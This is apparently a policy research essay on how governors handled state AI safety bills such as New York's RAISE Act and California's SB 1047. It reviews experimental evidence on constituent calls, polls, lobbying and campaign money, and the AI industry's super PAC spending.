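By 25 November 2026, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's data centre moratorium, and she had until the end of the year to decide, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Although the moratorium is not an AI safety bill, her handling of it shows another way a governor can replace what legislators passed.

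The legislature passed the one-year moratorium in June. On 14 July, Hochul issued an executive order that paused state permits for new large data centres for up to a year. Her office said the legislature's bill was complex and needed more work, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). An executive order needs no vote, so she could act and campaign on the result without first agreeing terms with legislators.

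The order is much narrower than the bill. It applies to projects that use more than 50 megawatts and has more exemptions. The bill also covers smaller centres and would create permanent rules, including special utility rates and a requirement for 90% renewable energy by 2040. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) quotes Assemblymember Bill Conrad, who voted for the bill and asked, "Why wouldn't she just sign our bill?" He expected the governor to seek amendments and said such talks usually last until December.

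Public opinion may have mattered more to the data centre moratorium than to the RAISE Act. In May, Hochul said she was not considering a full moratorium. Two months later she imposed one and made it a major theme of her campaign, while polls showed that voters were deeply sceptical of data centres. Technology companies were "kind of okay" with her order, Campbell told WAMC, but they strongly opposed the legislature's version.

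### Why a signature is a poor measure of success

Before Hochul's redraft became public, a market on the forecasting site Manifold put the chance of the RAISE Act becoming law at 80%. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* warned that the market would count any signature as a yes, even if the governor had substantially weakened the bill. The bill did become law, but supporters could not tell from the forecast whether the release ban would survive.

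Hochul signed the bill, but people can disagree about who won. During the talks, one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing a copy of SB 53, because the largest developers already had to comply with that law in California. After the deal, Bores said the sponsors had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Opponents of the release ban could also have claimed victory.

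Counting vetoes as failures and signatures as successes can also be misleading. If Vanel and Hochul agree on a new bill in 2027 that exempts fiction and art, most users could still get the warning he wanted, a year late. Vanel might then end up with more of the text of his vetoed bill than Bores and Gounardes kept of their original RAISE Act.

A better measure would compare what each group asked for in writing with what each version of the text contained. The comparison also has to include the final text. In December 2025 Hochul signed the June version of the bill, which banned the release of dangerous AI models. It was due to take effect after 90 days, but she did not sign the amendment until 27 March 2026. On a literal reading of the two laws, the ban was therefore in force for eight days.

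## Do messages from constituents change what politicians do?

Nobody can know how Governor Hochul would have handled the RAISE Act if no parents had written to her. The effect of such messages is easier to measure among legislators, because there are many of them. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which legislators will hear from constituents during a real campaign, then compare their votes with everyone else's. They choose at random because campaigners would otherwise contact the politicians they think they can win over, some of whom would have voted yes anyway.

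Two trials of messages from constituents found that a modest number of messages raised legislators' support for a bill by 12 to 20 percentage points. Trials of polls and lobbyists' briefings have had more mixed results, and no trial has tested messages to a governor.

### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the earlier trial with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. The coalition asked supporters to email legislators, and its software sent the emails only to legislators Bergan had picked at random. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a research guide for campaigners, reports that the emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. It describes the sample as the state's 120 legislators, but New Hampshire has 424, so the trial must have covered only some of them.

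*Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews this research, estimates that an average of about three emails per legislator had a 20-point effect. Three emails may be a lot in New Hampshire, where each legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. If half of the 120 legislators received emails and the votes were close, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so the true effect could be from 2 to 38 points. Statistical controls might narrow that range. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Here, a true effect of 5 points would reach statistical significance only if chance inflated the estimate to 18 or more.

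Bergan thought phone calls might work better than emails because more personal contact is more effective at getting people to vote (conclusion of his paper, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009).

In 2011, Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole tested whether constituents' calls affected votes on a Michigan bill to require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about a boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. They first sorted the legislators by party, chamber, past votes and other factors to make the groups similar. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive any calls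 were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

The number of calls had no detectable effect. Legislators in the 65-call group supported the bill slightly less than those assigned fewer calls, but the difference could be due to chance.

This estimate is also imprecise, because Michigan has only 148 legislators. If four in five legislators would have backed the bill anyway and half of all legislators received calls, the margin of error would be about 13 points without statistical controls. The forum post describes the result as statistically significant, but the true effect could still be far below 12 points. Bergan and Cole also looked for differences between kinds of legislator, such as Republicans and Democrats. They found none that were statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, but a trial this small could easily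 have missed them.

The result may not apply to AI bills, mainly because the Michigan bill concerned bullying, an issue that had little media coverage and on which the parties had not taken clear positions (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Bergan expects calls to have less effect on publicised or polarising issues. The group behind the Michigan campaign did little else to promote the bill, so for some legislators the calls may have been the first sign that any constituent cared.

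The Michigan callers also differed from many of those who called Newsom about SB 1047, who were responding to an appeal from a group they already followed. The Michigan callers had only answered the phone, so they may have been closer to ordinary voters, although each called only after a prompt from the campaign.

### Does it help to show politicians the polls?

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) tested whether legislators vote differently when they know what their voters think. Working with a newspaper, the researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They then sent a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their districts.

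Legislators who received results were much more likely to vote for the spending if their districts favoured it. Among legislators who did not receive results, the correlation between district opinion and votes was close to zero, 50CAN reports.

The polls brought votes closer to public opinion, so a legislator who learned that the district was lukewarm about a bill had a reason to vote no. A poll on an AI safety bill would likewise help its supporters only if it showed the governor more support than he or she expected. A governor who already assumes that most voters like the bill learns little from a poll that confirms it.

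The New Mexico trial covered one short session, with at most 56 legislators in each group. The survey averaged about 150 people in each of the state's 70 House districts, so the margin of error for a typical district was around eight points. Legislators may also have shared their results with colleagues in the control group, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Coppock (2014) tried to allow for this in *Information Spillovers* and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. But a correction (Coppock 2016) reported that a coding error had made some of those results wrong, so the larger estimate deserves little weight.

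Later experiments were less encouraging. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

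So few people opened the dashboard that the researchers could easily have missed a small improvement. They also measured legislators' beliefs rather than their votes. The results may differ from those in New Mexico mostly because of how the information was delivered. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators a result about a decision they were about to make, while Kalla and Porter asked busy people to look up data from a 2016 survey.

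Politicians can correct their mistakes about public opinion under some conditions. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, from the Midwest Political Science Association, describes a Swiss study in which legislators received prompts designed to stop them from relying on the examples that came to mind most easily. Their beliefs about voters became more accurate. Supporters of an AI safety bill may find it harder to get the governor's staff to read a poll than to get newspapers to report it.

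### Do facts from lobbyists work better?

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether expert information from lobbyists wins legislators' support. They ran four experiments in two unnamed states. In the first, a member of the legislature's staff gave some legislators the same briefing that the lobbyist gave.

| Experiment | Who provided information | Legislators in the trial | Measure of support | Effect in percentage points (95% range) |
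|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, in person | 81 | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills | −1.2 (−5 to 3) |
| The same experiment | Legislative staffer, in person | 81 | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills | 4.0 (−2 to 10) |
| Northern state, 2016 | A college's own lobbyist, by email | 210 | Tweeting support for education funding | −1.4 (−4 to 1) |
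| Northern state, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | Tweeting support for education funding | −0.9 (−4 to 2) |
| Northern state, 2018 | President of a colleges' trade association, by email | 196 | Tweeting support for student aid | 0 (nobody tweeted) |

The ranges follow from the published standard errors. None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and the first three experiments had enough observations to rule out effects as large as 12 points. The fourth is nearly useless as a test because no legislator in either group tweeted.

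These results do not show that lobbying is ineffective in general. In the northern state in 2016 and 2017, the lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet but sent only some of them a research sheet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the research sheet to the request. The lobbyists also made their case after the bills' contents were largely settled. Lobbyists may achieve more by changing a bill's text, as the negotiations over the RAISE Act showed.

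Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trusted the staffer more than the veteran. The raw figures seem to support this, with co-sponsorship at 26.7% when the staffer gave the briefing and 16.3% in the control group. But the staffer happened to brief legislators more often on two bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect was 4 percentage points, which chance could explain. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an effect of about 5 points, so the idea is plausible, but this trial adds little support for it.

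A. Yan found in 2020 that calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but found some evidence that constituents' calls did. This study is the closest to a replication of the Michigan trial, and it supports the earlier result only weakly. In 2022, Christian Grose and colleagues reported that lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but the lobbying worked only over dinner, not in the capitol building.

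### Why do the results differ?

Bergan's explanation is that legislators hear little from constituents about most bills, so a few calls stand out. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators that partly supports him. The number of messages did not affect how legislators responded on prominent issues, but more messages made them less responsive on obscure ones. The article argues that because an extra email now costs almost nothing to send, legislators judge messages by whether they trust the source.

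Bergan compared sending some messages with sending none, while the survey tested the effect of sending more, which may explain why their results on obscure issues seem to conflict. Both results could be true if the first few messages alert a legislator to an issue and later ones look like an organised campaign. Survey answers may also differ from what legislators do with real mail.

Messages may matter more when they give politicians new information. In New Mexico, legislators in the control group apparently didn't know what their districts thought about the spending, so the poll provided new information. Messages can also show politicians which constituents care enough to write, which a poll usually doesn't. A letter that repeats arguments the office has already heard adds much less information.

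Constituents' messages are most likely to sway a politician who is undecided, or who holds a view but doesn't care much about the issue. They are less likely to sway politicians who have already made up their minds. One legislator told the college lobbyist, "I am on board", so information could hardly have increased that legislator's support. A firm opponent is equally unlikely to change position after one more letter.

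Party positions could limit the effect further, because party leaders may punish legislators who vote against them. Camp and colleagues got null results both in a state with a Republican supermajority and in one with divided control, so party control alone probably doesn't explain why their lobbyists failed. None of the experiments tested the same campaign under different kinds of party control.

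Statisticians have a more general reason to doubt large effects. Many influences on the same decision cannot all be large, consistent and independent of one another, a constraint known as the piranha problem. If a few phone calls, a poll and a dinner each changed votes by 12 points whatever else was happening, legislators' positions would swing far more than they do. Either the large effects occur only in special conditions, or the trials have overestimated them.

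### What transfers from many legislators to one governor?

SB 1047 differed from the Michigan anti-bullying bill in almost every way that should affect how much a call matters. It had months of press coverage, and powerful people on both sides were lobbying Newsom. His staff could learn from a call that one more person supported the bill, but they hardly needed calls to know that it existed or that people cared about it.

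The campaign's 4,000 calls were also few for California's population, at about one for every 10,000 residents. New Hampshire's emails came to roughly one for every 1,000 people in a legislator's district. In Michigan, a House member assigned 22 calls received about one for every 4,000 people. California would need roughly 39,000 messages to match the New Hampshire rate and 9,500 to match Michigan's. More messages might still have made little difference, since the number of calls didn't seem to matter in Michigan.

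A governor's staff usually record calls only as a total. State legislators have fewer staff, and some answer their own phones, so a caller is more likely to reach the person who will decide.

Donors may find it easier than other constituents to reach senior officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman helped an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, randomly varying whether the request described the attendees as campaign donors or just as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the request mentioned donors, according to 50CAN. The experiment measured access to members of Congress and their senior staff, not votes. But if governors' offices behave similarly, a donor who opposes a bill has a better chance of explaining why in a meeting than other constituents on either side.

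Elections put different pressure on different officials. A state legislator answers to one district, and in a small district a few hundred angry voters can matter. A governor needs a statewide majority. Newsom could not run for governor again when he decided on SB 1047, but Hochul still faced an election when she signed the RAISE Act, so New York voters could hold her accountable more directly.

A sympathetic reply from a politician isn't good evidence of influence. In another experiment that 50CAN describes, Grose and colleagues sent US senators letters from constituents for and against immigration. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration actions when replying to a pro-immigration letter. A governor's office could likewise tailor its replies to please both supporters and opponents of an AI bill without changing its decision.

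In one respect, a governor is a better target for a campaign than a legislator. Changing one legislator's vote does not affect the outcome if the bill passes or fails by a wide margin, as most of the AI safety bills did. A governor's decision usually determines whether a bill becomes law, so a campaign that raises the chance of a signature by one percentage point raises the bill's chance of becoming law by almost as much.

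With only one governor to study, researchers could randomise bills. A coalition that supported hundreds of bills could draw lots to choose which ones its members would call about, then compare how many the governor signed in each group. At Newsom's 2024 veto rate of about 16%, a trial would need around 300 bills to have a good chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point effect, and around 42,000, or 35 years of California bills, to detect a one-point effect. Even then, the result would be an average over mostly obscure bills, and calls might have quite a different effect on a bill as prominent as SB 1047.

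### What is one call worth?

Experiments cannot measure how a campaign affects a governor, so any estimate of a single call's effect depends on an assumption. If the 4,000 calls for SB 1047 together raised the chance of a signature by one percentage point, for example from 20% to 21%, then the average call added 0.01 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0000025, or 2.5 chances in a million.

Despite that tiny probability, a call may still be worth the time if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a caller thinks signing the bill would be worth $10 million more to society than a veto. The average call is then worth 2.5 millionths of $10 million, or $25. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed effect and the stakes.

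| Rise in the chance of a signature from all 4,000 calls | Average rise per call | Value per call if a signature is worth $10 million | Value per call if a signature is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1 points | 0.25 in a million | $2.50 | $250 |
| 1 point | 2.5 in a million | $25 | $2,500 |
| 5 points | 12.5 in a million | $125 | $12,500 |
| 12 points, as in Michigan | 30 in a million | $300 | $30,000 |

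The last row is probably far too optimistic for SB 1047, given the opposition and Newsom's doubts. An effect of one point or less seems more plausible, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is one point, a tenth of a point or zero. That uncertainty alone changes the estimated value of a call by a factor of ten or more.

The value of a signature is just as hard to estimate, and it depends on what would happen after a veto. SB 53 followed a year after the veto of SB 1047, so the value of signing SB 1047 was partly that its duties were stricter and partly that they would have come sooner. Someone who thought those stricter duties would slow useful research could conclude that signing the bill would do more harm than good, and that each call that helped persuade the governor to sign it was harmful too.

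*Writing Your Representatives* attempts a fuller calculation for legislatures. It assumes smaller effects than those in the two Bergan trials and estimates how often a small shift in votes would change the result. On this model, changing one outcome in Michigan takes about 17,000 messages, with a 90% range from 6,200 to 130,000. The median cost per changed outcome, including the value of volunteers' time, is $440,000 in Michigan and $3.1 million in California.

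If each message costs the same in both states, the California figure implies about 120,000 messages per changed outcome, so each message has roughly an eight-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome. At that rate, 4,000 calls about SB 1047 would have raised the chance of a signature by about three percentage points. But the model describes votes in a legislature and rests on two trials, each on a single issue. The author acknowledges that the evidence is weak and warns against assuming that each message would have the same effect however large the campaign.

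Organisers also have to find people willing to call. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* reports a 2019 trial in which a UK anti-Brexit organisation tested emails asking supporters to write to their members of Parliament. The trial involved 119,362 supporters, including a control group that received no email. Of those emailed, 3.4% contacted their representative, compared with 0.1% of the control group. At that rate, a campaign would need to email about 120,000 supporters to produce 4,000 extra messages. Producing as many phone calls might require emailing more people, since many would rather fill in an online form than speak to a stranger.

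The average is also a poor guide to what the next call would add. If the first 100 calls alerted the governor's staff to public interest and produced the whole one-point rise, each of them would have added 100 chances in a million and the remaining 3,900 would have added nothing, but the average for all 4,000 would still be 2.5 in a million. In Michigan, more calls made no detectable difference, which fits this pattern better than one in which every call adds the same amount.

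Later calls could also matter more than earlier ones. Staff might tell the governor about calls on a bill only after the total passes some threshold, in which case the call that passes it could account for the whole effect. A caller who doesn't know the threshold can treat each call as having a small chance of being the decisive one. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8,000, and passing it would raise the chance of a signature by two percentage points, each call raises that chance by an average of 2.5 in a million.

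A person deciding whether to phone only needs to estimate the effect of one more call, but an organiser needs to estimate the effect of the whole campaign. At five minutes each, 4,000 calls take about 330 hours of volunteers' time, plus the organiser's own work. If the organiser expects those calls to raise the chance of the desired decision by one percentage point, they can compare that gain with what else volunteers could achieve in 330 hours, such as finding a few experts to write to the governor's staff about the text of the bill.

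## Do governors follow voters or organised interests?

Governors sign most of the bills they receive. In 2026, Governor Newsom signed 1,040 bills and vetoed 120, according to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (2026), so about nine in ten became law. Campaigners who ask a governor to sign a bill are therefore usually asking for something the governor would have done anyway. Vetoes are more revealing because they show what a governor will reject even after the legislature has passed it.

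### How often governors use the veto

The table covers the three states whose governors have decided on AI safety bills. The Illinois figure includes one amendatory veto.

| State and year | Bills sent to the governor | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| California, 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| California, 2026 | 1,160 | 120 | 10.3% |
| New York, 2025 | 856 | 140 | 16.4% |
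| Illinois, 2025 | 436 | 3 | 0.7% |

The earlier California figures come from Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025), the New York figures from New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025), and the Illinois figures from *Illinois Capitol Update* (2025), a newsletter from ICCTA, a community college association. Illinois looked similar in 2026. By 10 August, Governor Pritzker had signed over 350 of the nearly 400 bills legislators sent him, according to NPR Illinois' *Rideshare unionization, drug-pricing oversight, plastic pellet and light pollution bills become law* (2026).

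Over eight years, Newsom vetoed about 13% of the roughly 7,800 bills that reached him. CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026) puts the number he signed at roughly 8,000, but that is probably the number he received, rounded up. His veto rate was below 8% in 2021, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist, about half the 2024 rate. Rates varied far more under earlier governors. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) gives a 42-year average of 17.4%, with a low of just over 1% under Jerry Brown and a high of 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger.

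The veto rate understates how often Governor Hochul blocks or changes bills. Of the bills that New York's legislature passed in 2025, she vetoed or negotiated changes to 228, or 27%, according to New York Focus. About 88 of those became law with amendments, as the RAISE Act did.

### What predicts a veto

Klarner and Karch (2008), in *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, examined 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found that vetoes depended more on the governor's situation than on who the governor was. The governor's formal powers, the party balance in the legislature and the electoral cycle all helped to predict vetoes. Governors vetoed more when an override took more votes and when the other party ran the legislature. Personal background had little effect, though governors who had once been state legislators vetoed slightly less.

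Party control helps explain Schwarzenegger's record, since he was a Republican facing a Democratic legislature. It can't explain why Pritzker vetoes bills so much less often than Newsom and Hochul, because Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. Illinois's slightly lower override threshold is also unlikely to explain why vetoes are about twenty times rarer there.

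The timing of negotiations is a better explanation. On the day the House passed SB 315, Pritzker promised to sign it, so he had presumably settled any objections by then. Hochul does much of her bargaining after a bill has passed. Illinois's governor and legislature may disagree just as much, but resolve their disagreements before they can lead to a veto. The Illinois Policy Institute's *Pritzker vetoes 5th lowest of 16 Democrat-controlled states* treats his few vetoes as a failure of checks and balances. The institute, which favours free markets and often criticises Pritzker, doesn't consider early negotiation in its headline comparison, where four other Democratic governors vetoed even fewer bills.

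Political scientists have also found that governors nearing a term limit tend to veto more, perhaps because they no longer need the legislature's goodwill. Newsom, however, vetoed a smaller share of bills in his last year than in any of the previous four. One governor's final year doesn't disprove a pattern found across many states, but it shows that such patterns may not predict a particular decision.

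None of these predictors identifies which bills a governor will veto. Cost is the most common reason given for vetoes in New York, where Hochul cited it for about half of hers in 2025. That reason barely applies to most AI safety bills, which place their main costs on developers. Newsom's usual reasons include redundancy and cost, according to LAist, but he also blocks bills because they are controversial or powerful interests oppose them.

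Some of Hochul's vetoes in 2025 fit that last description. Business groups had long lobbied against a law requiring limited liability companies to disclose their owners, and she vetoed a bill that would have kept it working after federal rules changed. She also vetoed a ban on subscription fees for features already built into a car, which had passed with only two votes against. But organised interests were on both sides when she vetoed a bill requiring two-person crews on subway trains. The transport workers' union had lobbied aggressively for the bill, while transit planners and some watchdog groups had asked her to veto it.

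Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes Governor Hochul as balancing policies that unions and similar groups support against those that industry supports. Signing the RAISE Act with most of its text replaced fits that description, but a governor who didn't care about either side and preferred moderate bills would have done the same.

Governors often reject an idea they have rejected before. Hochul has vetoed some version of a bill to strengthen consumers' voice in utility pricing five years in a row, and the Grieving Families Act four times. Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before, according to Stocktonia (2025), a local news site. Supporters of all these bills had at least another year to campaign after the first veto. Newsom did sign a second bill from SB 1047's supporters, but it was much weaker.

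### How often does policy match what most voters want?

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested how closely state laws follow public opinion in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). National polls rarely include enough people from a small state to measure its views. Lax and Phillips therefore used the national data to estimate how opinion varied with people's characteristics and where they lived, then weighted the results by the makeup of each state's population. This gave them estimates of support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education.

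"The Democratic Deficit in the States" (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found that states were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. For example, if a law has 55% support in one state and 75% in another, and only the second adopts it, the states are responding to opinion, but the majority in the first state still doesn't have the law it wants.

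Policy matched majority opinion better on high-salience issues, and in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions. Interest groups mattered more to whether policy was too liberal or too conservative for voters than to how often it differed from what they wanted. Strong interest groups didn't consistently make states worse at following the majority.

AI safety bills fit this account fairly well. Pollsters have found majorities for safety rules in nearly every state where they have asked, but most states have not passed such a law. Voters also rank AI well below the economy as an issue, and low salience is one reason Lax and Phillips would expect policy to match opinion poorly. Hochul moved towards public opinion faster on data centres, which voters raised far more readily than safety duties.

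The study can't show how a governor handled any one bill, because it compares public opinion with the laws on the books, which reflect the decisions of legislators, governors and sometimes courts. A popular idea counts as a mismatch whether the legislature never takes it up or the governor vetoes it. The study also relies on poll questions, and support for an AI safety bill can depend heavily on how a pollster describes it.

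### Do ordinary voters matter once other groups are counted?

The best-known evidence that politicians don't follow voters comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They studied 1,779 proposed changes in federal policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income people and people near the top of the income range, recorded which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether it happened within four years.

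Gilens and Page found that policy was more likely to change when more middle-income Americans wanted it to. But when they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, those preferences had substantial independent effects and middle-income opinion had almost none.

Critics objected that the study could not separate the groups well enough to support such a strong conclusion. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose views policy follows. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out that the original model explained little of the variation in which proposals succeeded, and questioned whether its method could reliably detect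 the influence of middle-income voters.

Gilens replied that agreeing with the affluent is not the same as having influence. If middle-income voters get a policy only when richer people also want it, they lose whenever the two groups disagree. That is a fair point, but it makes the dispute harder to resolve, because only the few cases where the groups disagree can show whether middle-income voters have influence.

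The conflict over SB 1047 was mainly between a broad but weakly committed public and particular companies, investors and politicians, so the comparison between income groups may not be the important one for AI safety bills. Even Californians who worked in technology mostly supported the bill in the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll. Gilens and Page found that business groups had more influence than groups with mass membership, which would have favoured the bill's opponents. But they studied Congress and the president, and a state governor deciding alone on a bill may behave differently.

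### What campaign money can buy

The clearest evidence that money buys access is still Kalla and Broockman's 2016 experiment. Congressional offices offered meetings with senior officials far more often when the request said that the people who wanted to attend were donors. All of them were donors, whatever the request said, so the offices must have been reacting to the mention of donations.

Access is useful while a decision is still open, but researchers who study votes find weaker effects. *The Influence of Interest Groups on State Legislative Behavior* (Jenkins, 2011) cites an earlier review of studies of Congress, which found signs that contributions influenced roughly 25–35% of the votes examined. In most cases, donors seem to have given to politicians who already agreed with them.

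Jenkins tried to allow for this in a study of votes by 210 legislators in Colorado, Illinois and Missouri in 1997 and 1998. The legislators had placed themselves on a scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, so she could compare the votes of those with similar views who had received different amounts of money. Contributions were still linked to votes in a significant minority of cases, most often when they came from business or labour. The results were modest even though none of the three states then limited contributions to legislative candidates from companies, unions or political committees.

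Scholars have suggested that money matters most when an issue is technical, gets little attention and doesn't divide the parties. AI safety bills largely meet those conditions, though SB 1047 received heavy press coverage. But the same scholars expect money to work better when public opinion favours the donor's position and no other group opposes it. Opponents of the AI safety bills had neither advantage, since most polls found majorities in favour, and Anthropic, several unions and well-organised advocacy groups supported at least some of the bills.

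The evidence for the role of visibility is also mixed. Jenkins found that the pattern of influence differed between her three states, and that visibility did not explain it in all of them. The fact that few voters understood SB 1047 therefore does not show that technology donors decided its fate.

Cheaper tactics can work too, at least in a legislature. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) studied 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on subjects affected by climate change. California committees publish lists of the organisations that wrote to them about each bill. Bills with support letters from a wider variety of organisations were more likely to get through committee, even after the researchers allowed for lobbying. The relationship was strongest when established organisations lobbied little or not at all.

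Organisations may have been more willing to write letters for bills that were already likely to pass, so the letters did not necessarily help the bills pass. The theory behind the result is still plausible. If a hospital, a farm group and a neighbourhood association all support a bill, a legislator learns that its support is broad, which a hundred letters from one group wouldn't show.

In the same study, Cohen and colleagues found that 41% of the bills they examined failed in committee, but only 2% lost a floor vote. Organised opponents have their best chance to kill a bill in committee, and the bills that reach the governor are the ones they failed to stop. A governor's high signing rate therefore partly reflects earlier defeats that veto counts leave out. SB 1047 got through committee with support from unions, academics and actors, but the governor vetoed it, so a diverse coalition may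 help more with legislators than with a governor.

### The AI industry's election money

Far more AI money has gone into elections than into disclosed lobbying on any of these bills. Most of the election money has come from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them.

Leading the Future is the main super PAC working for lighter regulation. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* names OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the donors to its network. Public First Action, which has ties to Anthropic, supports candidates who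 favour safety rules.

Groups favouring regulation had spent more by late June, when Fortune (2026) put total spending by AI-related super PACs on the 2026 elections at more than $50 million. "Pro-safety" groups accounted for nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups for $22 million. Leading the Future still had far more in reserve, judging by what it had raised.

The two sides opposed each other directly in only one race, the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat on 23 June. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him because of that bill and his other work on AI. Public First Action spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. AdImpact ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary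 on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher by roughly four percentage points. In his concession speech, Bores said that some of the world's most powerful people had wanted "to make me an example".

Bores lost to Lasher by four points, so the $8 million in attack advertising against him could have made the difference, but so could any of Lasher's advantages. Lasher was the chosen successor of Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, and had the support of former mayor Michael Bloomberg. AI groups also spent more for Bores than against him. The result isn't clear evidence that voters rejected AI regulation either, since they were choosing between two Democratic legislators on many issues.

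A governor might still have learned from the race that regulating AI can attract well-funded opposition. Bores's work on it drew millions of dollars in spending against him, although it also drew millions in his favour. This may have mattered less to Hochul than to most governors, because Lasher used to work for her and she stood beside him on the night he won.

### Which of these sums could affect a governor?

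A smaller sum may matter more to a governor's decision on a bill than a larger one if it reached people who could talk to the governor in time.

| Sum | Who spent or raised it | Could it have affected a governor's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Over $250,000 | American Innovators Network, on lobbying contracts in New York in 2025 | Yes. It paid for contact with officials in the year Hochul decided on the RAISE Act. |
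| Over $100,000 | The same group, on digital ads about New York bills | Yes, since some ads urged people to write to Hochul, but this is a small budget for a large state. |
| Nearly $800,000 | Facebook and Google, on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024 | Partly. It covered dozens of policies and ended before SB 1047 reached Newsom. |
| Over $100,000 each | Technology donors to Newsom's defence in the 2021 recall | Yes, through access and gratitude, though they gave three years before the veto. |
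| About $8 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Only as a warning. The vote came six months after Hochul signed. |
| About $11 million | Public First Action, for Bores | Only as a sign that politicians who regulate AI can find wealthy allies. |
| Over $100 million | Raised by Leading the Future by June 2026 | As a threat to a governor with another election ahead, but it went mainly to other races. |

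The lobbying figures are too incomplete to compare bills fairly. California requires lobbyists' employers to list the bills they lobbied on each quarter, but not to report how much they spent on each one. If a company lists forty bills and reports spending $400,000, outsiders can't tell whether it spent $10,000 on SB 1047 or most of the total.

Super PAC money could affect a governor before anyone spends it. Hochul faced an election in November 2026. An anonymous source claimed that attacks on Bores frightened her, and most of the super PAC money was still unspent when she rewrote his bill. Newsom, a possible presidential candidate, also has reason to care about a national fund of that size.

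Pritzker's decision is some evidence that the Manhattan race did not strongly deter governors from signing AI safety bills. He signed SB 315, the next such bill to become law, less than two weeks after Bores lost. OpenAI had endorsed the bill, even though its co-founder was funding Leading the Future. But Pritzker had promised in May to sign it, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing.

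### What can one signature tell us?

A governor's signature is weak evidence that the campaign for a bill worked, because governors sign most bills. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief based on evidence, shows how weak that evidence is.

Suppose that governors sign 85% of bills anyway, and that an effective campaign would raise this to 95%. Someone who is unsure whether campaigns of this kind are effective should multiply the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

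0.95 ÷ 0.85 = 1.12

A person who started at 50% would move to about 53% after seeing one signature. They would need to see 21 signatures in a row to reach odds of ten to one.

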